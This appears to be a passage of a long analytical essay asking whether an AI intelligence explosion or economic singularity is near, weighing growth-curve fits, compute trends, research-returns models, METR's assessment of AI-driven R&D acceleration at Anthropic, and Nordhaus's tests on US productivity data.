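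| Fit | Data | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* | World output | 1979 |
| Hanson's rejected hyperbola | World output | 2004 |
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population | 2026 |
| *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* | Population | 2044 |
| Roodman | World output | 2047 |
| Hawkins | Five mindsteps | 2053 |
| Nottale and colleagues | Economic crises | about 2080 |

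Three of the seven dates have already passed. Faster-than-exponential growth is also easy to find. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, find it in the main American stock indices since 1790 and 1871, as well as in population and output. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, calls the usefulness of such fits "debatable", and they seem less useful than that suggests.

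### S-curves

The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that growth which looks explosive is usually the first half of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, *X′* = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, which grows almost exponentially while *X* is small and slows as *X* approaches the ceiling *K*. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level and the first doubling takes 12 months, the fifth takes 12.3 months, the seventh 13.2, the eighth 14.7 and the ninth 19.3. A tenth doubling would exceed the ceiling, so it never happens. The curve therefore looks exponential until its last two or three doublings.

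Modis collected turning points in the history of life and technology and estimated how much complexity each one added. According to Sandberg, the best fit was a single logistic curve, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major changes was doubling every decade. Modis attacked Kurzweil's method and questioned whether the data points were independent.

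This evidence can't settle the disagreement. People choose the turning points and remember recent ones better, which makes change seem to accelerate whether or not it did. For example, the printing press and the World Wide Web get separate entries, while a hundred thousand years of improvements in stone tools may get one.

Kurzweil's reply, that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, has some support. Sandberg cites work by François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who found faster-than-exponential growth in several fields, made up of smaller logistic (S-shaped) curves. But small S-curves can also add up to one large S-curve, as a commenter on Garfinkel's post observed. If one kind of chip or training method levels off, or another replaces it, that is therefore weak evidence about overall growth.

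### The measured curves for AI

The training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that between 2019 and 2025 the performance of leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, and their power demand grew 2.0-fold a year, doubling about every year. A single growth rate can't show whether the doubling time is changing, because calculating one assumes that the doubling time is constant. To detect a change, one has to compare growth rates from separate periods.

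The doubling time for training compute first shrank and then lengthened. In analyses from 2018 and 2019, OpenAI estimated that the compute used for the largest training runs had doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. Someone fitting a hyperbola to those two periods in 2018 could have projected infinite compute within a few years. Hanson's kind of jump would have described the trend better, since the doubling time then settled at about five months.

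OpenAI's own models show the lengthening more clearly.

| Step | Compute multiplied by | Months between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 75 | 15 | 2.5 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67 | 34 | 5.5 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10 | 23 | 7 months |

GPT-5 then probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. This is the opposite of the accelerating growth that a hyperbola requires, but these are estimates for one company, and release dates depend on business as well as engineering.

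The newest supercomputer figures, by contrast, suggest that growth is accelerating. In March 2025 the leading machine was xAI's Colossus, with about 200,000 H100-class chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1,475,000. That is a 7.4-fold increase in about twenty months, or 3.3-fold a year, which shortens the doubling time from nine months to seven. But Epoch AI's estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and if this one is that much too high, yearly growth is only 2.7-fold. The early November power figure for the same site gives about 2.8-fold. The estimated growth rate has changed too much within a few weeks to support a claim of acceleration yet.

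How long a series must be to reveal hyperbolic growth depends on *ε*. If an analyst splits a series in half and can measure the growth rate in each half to within 10%, the second rate has to be about 28% higher than the first to stand out from the noise. In hyperbolic growth over *n* doublings, the rate rises between the halves by a factor of 2^(*εn*/2). If *ε* is 0.1, a detectable rise takes about seven doublings, which is three years for training compute, five for supercomputer performance and seven for power. If *ε* is 0.01, it takes about 71 doublings, or thirty years even for training compute. A strong hyperbola like Roodman's should show up after only a few doublings. The existing series are therefore long enough to make strong hyperbolic growth in compute unlikely, but weak hyperbolic growth could go undetected for decades.

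The best-known recent use of a hyperbola in AI forecasting is the timelines forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. It extrapolated METR's time horizons for software tasks, which measure what models can do. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, which corresponds to an *ε* of about 0.15. The remaining doublings together take ten times as long as the next one, so if the next takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite in five years.

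The forecasters chose the 10% by judgement, since a few years of data from a small number of leading models could not have determined it. Oddly, the date also doesn't depend on how good the systems are now. If the horizon first doubles in six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it becomes infinite in five years, whether it starts at one minute or one week. An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because a system that could finish any software task a skilled person can, however long, would have one by definition. That wouldn't make the system infinitely intelligent, or even very fast.

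Even a clear fall in the doubling time of compute or power could result from buying more equipment, without any contribution from smarter machines. If SpaceX's power grows from 1.4 GW in June 2026 to the estimated 13 GW at the end of 2027, it will have doubled every five to six months, twice as fast as the trend for leading machines. SpaceX could achieve that by ordering more chips and gas turbines.

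## Does more computing make AI research speed itself up?

A company can make its computing power grow faster by buying more chips, but Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. A standard economic model of research reduces his argument to a comparison between two numbers.

### Two numbers that decide the outcome

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. If a better algorithm halves the computing that each one needs, *A* doubles, and so does the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation of this kind, in which *S* is total research effort and *α* is a constant:

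(*dA/dt*)/*A* = *α* · *S*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* measures the returns to research effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, it is lower. The other exponent, *β*, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software gets better. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, *S* rises in proportion to *A*, which leaves

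(*dA/dt*)/*A* ∝ *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Each time *A* doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*λ*−*β*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the last. If *β* = 1, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last when *λ* is 1.2, and about 1.23 times as long when *λ* is 0.7. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| Doubling | *λ* = 1.2 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 0.7 |
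|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

The first column follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity after 7.7 years. AI also does all the research in the last column, which never reaches infinity, but software there still becomes a thousand times as efficient within about thirty years.

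Taken literally, a *λ* of 1.2 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to believe of any research team. But to cross the threshold, *λ* only has to be larger than *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling still takes about 7% less time than the one before. The ratio *λ*/*β* plays much the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's chain of improvements, with the advantage that people can try to estimate it.

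### What the past suggests about the returns

If software improves at a steady rate while companies steadily increase their research effort, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *λ*/*β* then equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI companies. It assumes that efficiency has tripled each year and that staff and experimental computing have roughly tripled too, which makes the ratio 1, exactly the threshold.

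That answer is suspiciously neat, and it comes from round figures. Other efficiency estimates they cite give quite different ratios, even if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | *λ*/*β* | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
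| 3.5-fold | All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 2.10 | 0.47 |

Earlier work doesn't settle the matter. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI examined the returns to research in several fields in 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the results as imperfect and mixed, though the results allow for a ratio above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the same question for Forethought in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that neither the Epoch nor the Forethought study found that software progress would accelerate if research effort stayed fixed. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on AI adding to that effort.

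The returns need not stay constant either. A later simulation by Davidson and Houlden for Forethought includes the distance between present software and the limits of what any software could do. Some of those limits are close. If the code that runs a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's possible speed, better code can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues also consider AI that can improve only part of the process. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The total would fall by about half and stay there until someone improved the other step, but a graph of the first few months would look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

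### When researchers have to wait for chips

In the equation so far, research effort rises in step with the number of AI researchers. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million researchers and no additional chips, most of them might be stuck waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, *σ*, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, researchers can make up for missing chips, for instance by designing or choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total research effort. The next table shows how that effort changes as AI researchers multiply, assuming that the chips for experiments stay fixed and that chips and labour have equal weight.

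| *σ* | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times the effort |
| 1 | 3.2 times the effort | 32 times the effort |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times the effort |

At *σ* = 0.5, adding researchers can never more than double research effort. An explosion would then need a negative *β*, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

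Even the middle case, *σ* = 1, can change whether AI research speeds itself up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this value for research across the whole economy and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development (R&D) spending. If that weight applied to AI, the effective *λ* in the favourable column of the first table would fall from 1.2 to 0.84, and each doubling would take 12% longer than the last.

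Training compute may also limit how much better algorithms can help. Algorithmic improvements so far have helped large models more than small ones, according to work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Cunningham and colleagues cite. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the level of algorithmic progress and *T* is training compute. With *T* = 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more unless *T* also grows. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because companies kept buying large computers, and might have found other kinds if the supply of chips had stopped growing.

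### Opposite answers from the same 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. When computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy far more computing per researcher if it can easily replace researchers with computing, but not if it needs them in fixed proportions. So *σ* is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

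The data are rough. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and don't separate researchers from other staff. Some wages come from financial statements, but others come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is for research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was always a third of training compute because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

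Epoch AI later estimated that only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. This error doesn't matter if it was the same every year, because the regression absorbs any constant factor. But if the ratio of research to training compute changed over the decade, both of the paper's results could be wrong.

In the first specification, research effort depends on labour and the total amount of research computing. The price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, and companies responded by buying so much more computing that labour's share of their spending fell. The estimated *σ* is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

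The second specification replaces total computing with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs a thousand times as much of it, each full-sized experiment costs a hundred times as much. Measured this way, computing became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it, so they must have needed the experiments. This estimate of *σ* is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

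The second specification fits the data better, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86% for the first. But research computing is set at a third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and this alone would produce a close fit. Whitfill and Wu concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong, because fixing the ratio amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed. On the other hand, if the first specification were right, adding training compute to it should not have changed the estimate of *σ*, but it clearly did.

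The first result is also uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.49 for the years since 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. A different calculation of compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible.

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a team can learn the same thing from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind makes no difference in the long run, but one that grew as AI researchers improved would ease the computing bottleneck. The data can't show whether the advantage would grow, because they end in 2024 and were analyzed on the assumption that AI had not yet contributed to the research.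 Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, but if the company uses the saving to build a more ambitious model, its next full-sized experiment will take as large a share of its computing as the last.

### What this means for watching compute

If computing tightly limits AI research, its growth largely determines how fast AI can improve, and a long stall in chip supply would be good evidence that no explosion was coming. A software explosion could happen without any new hardware milestone if that limit is loose. *When AI Builds AI*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

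Even with a tight bottleneck, the figure to follow may be research computing divided by the computing needed for the largest model, as in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, rather than total computing. A company with 100 units for research and a largest model that takes 10 can run ten full-sized experiments. If it triples both, it can still run only ten. Outsiders can't infer this ratio from the opening of a data centre unless the company also announces how it will divide the chips, which companies seldom do.

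More capable AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model. The loop could keep progress accelerating even when research on fixed hardware would not, and it would also produce hardware milestones. But investors fund much of AI companies' spending based on their expectations, so the same milestones would appear if investors believed in the loop, even if it didn't work.

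### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how far AI speeds up its own development, because outsiders can't see how companies use their chips. In September the company published one such measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works unsupervised. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

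IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic calculated this. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how the work was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The people who did the work might have rated it differently.

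The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because the other 74% probably got faster too, or lower, because Claude's share could have gone to tasks that weren't holding anyone up. The index comes closest to measuring the share of research that only people can do, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats separately from the cost of running AI. In that model the tasks complement one another, so cheaper AI has limited use while people still have to do some of them. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments.

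OpenAI has mostly published measures of inputs. In July it said that the share of its research computing devoted to writing code with its own models had grown 100-fold in six months, which may be less dramatic than it sounds if the original share was tiny. A chart from its September report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably wouldn't use that much unless it helped, although they aren't spending their own money.

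There is less evidence of what the agents achieve without people. METR gave six AI models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each further 1% taking roughly 16 hours of work. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. Progress was hard because they started from an already highly optimised version. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It can clear the low branches quickly, but this is weak evidence of how it will do higher up.

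### A twofold acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from an outside investigation by METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

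The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a 1.9-fold increase in the rate at which scores rose, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. An outsider who tracked total computing would have missed the acceleration, whatever its size, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

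That finding answers a doubt from May, when Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating, partly because Anthropic's Mythos was a single data point and its jump in capability might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress hasn't otherwise changed. Only the scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

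If training compute didn't grow any faster, everything else must have improved much faster. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year and its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, like those of the industry as a whole. Effective compute would then have grown 15-fold a year. If the index rises steadily with each doubling of effective compute, a pace 1.9 times as fast requires growth of 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year. Dividing by the fivefold growth in training compute leaves about 34-fold a year for algorithms and data, compared with threefold before. Either the research has become far more productive or the index exaggerates the gain. METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate, because it relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

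METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, mostly to AI assisting people, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A better training method can speed up progress for a while even if people invented it without AI's help.

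The result also counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, because AI assistance could hardly have added so much if *σ* were close to zero. But METR's finding about compute concerns training, and Anthropic may have used more of its chips for experiments or for running agents. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times during the investigation.

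Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also promised the company's own analysis within weeks. His reason for secrecy is sensible if the finding is right, but the redactions make that hard to check.

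Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The system card for its Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself. The confidence interval starts at 1.5 and the data cover only a year, so it is harder to establish that a doubling has been sustained than that it has occurred.

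### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

If AI tools made researchers twice as productive and then brought no further gains, progress would continue at the higher speed without the ongoing acceleration that an explosion requires. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Anthropic's inputs were still growing, so METR's result can't show whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

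They propose a test that uses the ECI. If *λ*/*β* is 1, then to maintain the pace of progress, research effort must double each time software efficiency doubles, because further ideas become harder to find. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so each extra point must raise research effort by about 15% to maintain that pace. If it raises effort by more, progress accelerates by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

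Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, well below 15%. They also consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

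However, the 15% requirement depends heavily on the returns to research. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year and research effort threefold, *λ*/*β* is 2.1 and the requirement drops to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. At a ratio of 0.83, the requirement rises to 18%. The test is a useful way to organise the question, but we can't yet answer it with the available numbers.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what others had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A twelvefold gain averages at least 15% a point only if the new model scores no more than 18 points above 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 was already 16 above it. But the latest step matters more than the average. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points, so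 the reported doubling since Mythos 5 would pass the test if the internal model is less than five points ahead of it.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into answering them, and a person who writes code twelve times as fast doesn't make the company's research twelve times as fast. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, including its small sample and the wording of its questions. If the polls are informative, the difference between the twelvefold gain staff reported and the twofold acceleration METR measured suggests that something other than the speed of individual work is holding research back.

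An experiment could show how progress in AI research depends on labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. Companies could also run a survey, which would be cheaper than the experiment, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice as much of both.

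## Do economic statistics show a singularity approaching?

If AI is speeding up research, total output should eventually grow faster. Machines taking over skilled jobs, which Vinge described as a sign of the singularity, would also show up in official statistics on output, wages and profits. In most economists' models, cheap computing speeds up growth across the whole economy only if computers can replace the other inputs to production.

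### Nordhaus's condition

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015), gives the best-known account of this condition. Nordhaus revised the paper in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021. He defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under four years. Growth that fast would count even if no machine surpassed human intelligence.

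Nordhaus starts from the observation that an economy doesn't run on information alone. People can't eat what their phones produce, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials. He reduces this to a function with two inputs:

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *L*)

*Y* is output, *K* is the stock of information capital, such as computers and software, and *A* is how productive each unit of it is. *L* stands for labour and every other input. Better computers raise *A*, and *AK* is the effective amount of information capital. People invest a fixed share of output in more *K* each year.

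Everything then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, *σ*. If it is constant, the function can be written as

*Y* = [*a*(*AK*)^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

and *a* is a constant weight. When capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about *σ*% more of it per worker. If *σ* is above 1, the extra quantity outweighs the lower price, and capital takes a growing share of income. If *σ* is below 1, capital's share shrinks even though firms use more of it.

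Suppose capital starts with 30% of income and labour with 70%, a ratio of 0.43. The ratio is proportional to (*AK*/*L*)^*ρ*. At an elasticity of 1.25, *ρ* is 0.2, so tenfold growth in effective capital multiplies the ratio by 10^0.2, or 1.58, raising it to 0.68 and capital's share to about 40%. At an elasticity of 0.8, *ρ* is −0.25, and the same growth cuts the ratio to 0.24 and capital's share to about 19%. The table extends the example, with labour fixed throughout.

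| Effective capital multiplied by | *σ* = 0.8 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Capital share 19%, output × 1.8 | Capital share 30%, output × 2.0 | Capital share 40%, output × 2.2 |
| 100 | Capital share 12%, output × 2.5 | Capital share 30%, output × 4.0 | Capital share 52%, output × 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | Capital share 1%, output × 3.9 | Capital share 30%, output × 63 | Capital share 87%, output × 4,800 |

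The three cases barely differ in the first row, but they do in the last. At an elasticity of 0.8, output can never exceed about 4.2 times its starting level, even with unlimited computing. Once a restaurant's accounting costs nothing, better accounting software can't make its meals any cheaper, because the restaurant still needs cooks. Very abundant compute can therefore have little effect on total output.

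Nordhaus simulated the favourable case with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and a 10% yearly improvement in the productivity of capital. After about 70 years, growth in output exceeded the range of his chart. Growth accelerated, even though the rate of technical improvement stayed constant, because capital's share of income approached 100%. The economy was then using information capital to make more information capital, and each year's investment was more productive than the last. Output then grows as the exponential of an exponential, as knowledge does in Kurzweil's law.

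In this simulation, workers' share of income falls towards zero, but total output grows so fast that by year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year.

Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could accelerate growth by spending more on digital goods as prices fell. This shift could raise growth only to the rate at which the digital industries improve, so it wouldn't produce a singularity. In American data on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929, the categories whose prices fell fastest instead tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

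### The six tests

Nordhaus derived tests from the model and applied them to American data. The table gives the list in the 2017 revision.

| Test | What the data showed | Result | Time until 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous | |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and only 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | |
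| Rising share of income for capital | An increase of nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative | |
| Information capital rising as a share of all capital | A rise since 1960, led by software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the IT industry | No general acceleration between 1987 and 2014 | Negative | |

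The result is ambiguous for the most important number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The estimate for the whole period is slightly above 1 if technical progress favoured capital and labour equally, but below 1 if it steadily favoured one of them. It is hard to tell from the data which assumption is right. Earlier studies that Nordhaus reviews also fall on both sides of 1, with one finding 1.25 and another 0.7. He concludes that the data provide weak evidence on this question, if any.

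Nordhaus gets his dates by extending the two positive trends in a straight line. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the recent pace, the share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take twenty years. This is a crude way to predict an acceleration, and Nordhaus himself calls it "a primitive exercise".

The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of new technology. If statisticians underestimated how much airlines' computers had improved, airlines would seem to achieve more with the same equipment, and their measured productivity would surge. Nordhaus found no such surge across industries outside IT. This test doesn't cover technology products that consumers buy directly, which he put at about 2.5% of the economy. He calculated that underestimating their improvement by 10% a year would hide 0.025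 percentage points of growth, but the correct figure is 0.25 percentage points (10% of 2.5%). That is a quarter of the productivity growth he measured for 2000–14, though still far below a growth rate of 20%.

A forum summary of the paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists falling capital prices and accelerating wages as tests instead of the elasticity and the hidden gains. Most of its tests also fail, and the rest point to a singularity a century or more away.

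Robin Hanson's review of the 2015 draft, *Failed Singularity Model*, noted that the data contradicted four of the six predictions and that the best estimates of the elasticity were also below 1. He wrote that the model was "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity", though he thought it set a good standard, and he asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better. His assessment seems fair, because the tests count against a particular mechanism, in which information capital gradually displaces labour across the whole economy. They are much weaker evidence about an explosion that begins inside a few AI companies.

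### Why the figures could come too late

In the published introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, Nordhaus wrote that the tests could provide early warning of a singularity. Whether they can depends on how suddenly it arrives. The American government publishes productivity figures about five weeks after each quarter ends and then revises them. If Vinge was right that the post-human era would follow within a month or two, it could be well under way before the government published the data for that quarter.

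A slower singularity could also go unnoticed for years. Suppose AI computing earns 0.3% of national income today and its effective amount grows 2.5-fold a year, the pace at which leading AI supercomputers improved between 2019 and 2025. Its contribution to growth is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. Using Nordhaus's function, with the quantities of everything else held fixed, the contribution changes as follows.

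| Years from now | Share of income at *σ* = 1.25 | Yearly growth it adds | Yearly growth it adds at *σ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7 points | 0.09 points |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.7 points | 0.03 points |
| 15 | 4.5% | 4.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 20 | 11% | 9.6 points | Almost nothing |
| 25 | 23% | 21 points | Almost nothing |

The starting share is illustrative, and 25 years at this pace would multiply effective computing by about nine billion. Even so, in Nordhaus's model a singularity could be 25 years away and add less than half a percentage point of growth over the next five years, which is smaller than ordinary fluctuations. The two elasticities also start from the same contribution, so we can't distinguish them from a single year's growth figure.

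The period Nordhaus chose also matters. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. Nearly all of Nordhaus's data come from the steady period. One reply to the forum summary makes the same criticism of short-run data, but its writer takes the data seriously because periods of acceleration tend to cluster. Several decades of stagnation therefore make a sudden explosion less likely in the next few decades. The writer thought this should delay the date Roodman's model predicts by at least 20 to 40 years.

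### The tests at the end of 2026

The latest official figures, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, cover July to September 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The year-on-year figure is the better guide because single quarters are very noisy. For example, growth in the same quarter of 2025 was first reported as 4.9% (RTTNews, *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3*, 2026), but productivity rose by only 2.3% in 2025 as a whole, after 3.2% in 2024 (Parkiet, *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, 2026).

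Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. So the test that failed most clearly in 2017 is now weakly positive if one compares those two periods, but negative if one looks only at the slowdown since 2024. If growth kept rising by 0.7 percentage points a decade, it would take about 250 years to reach 20%. Output per hour also differs from the measure Nordhaus used, which subtracts the contribution of capital. A company that gives its staff more computers can raise output per hour without any improvement in technology.

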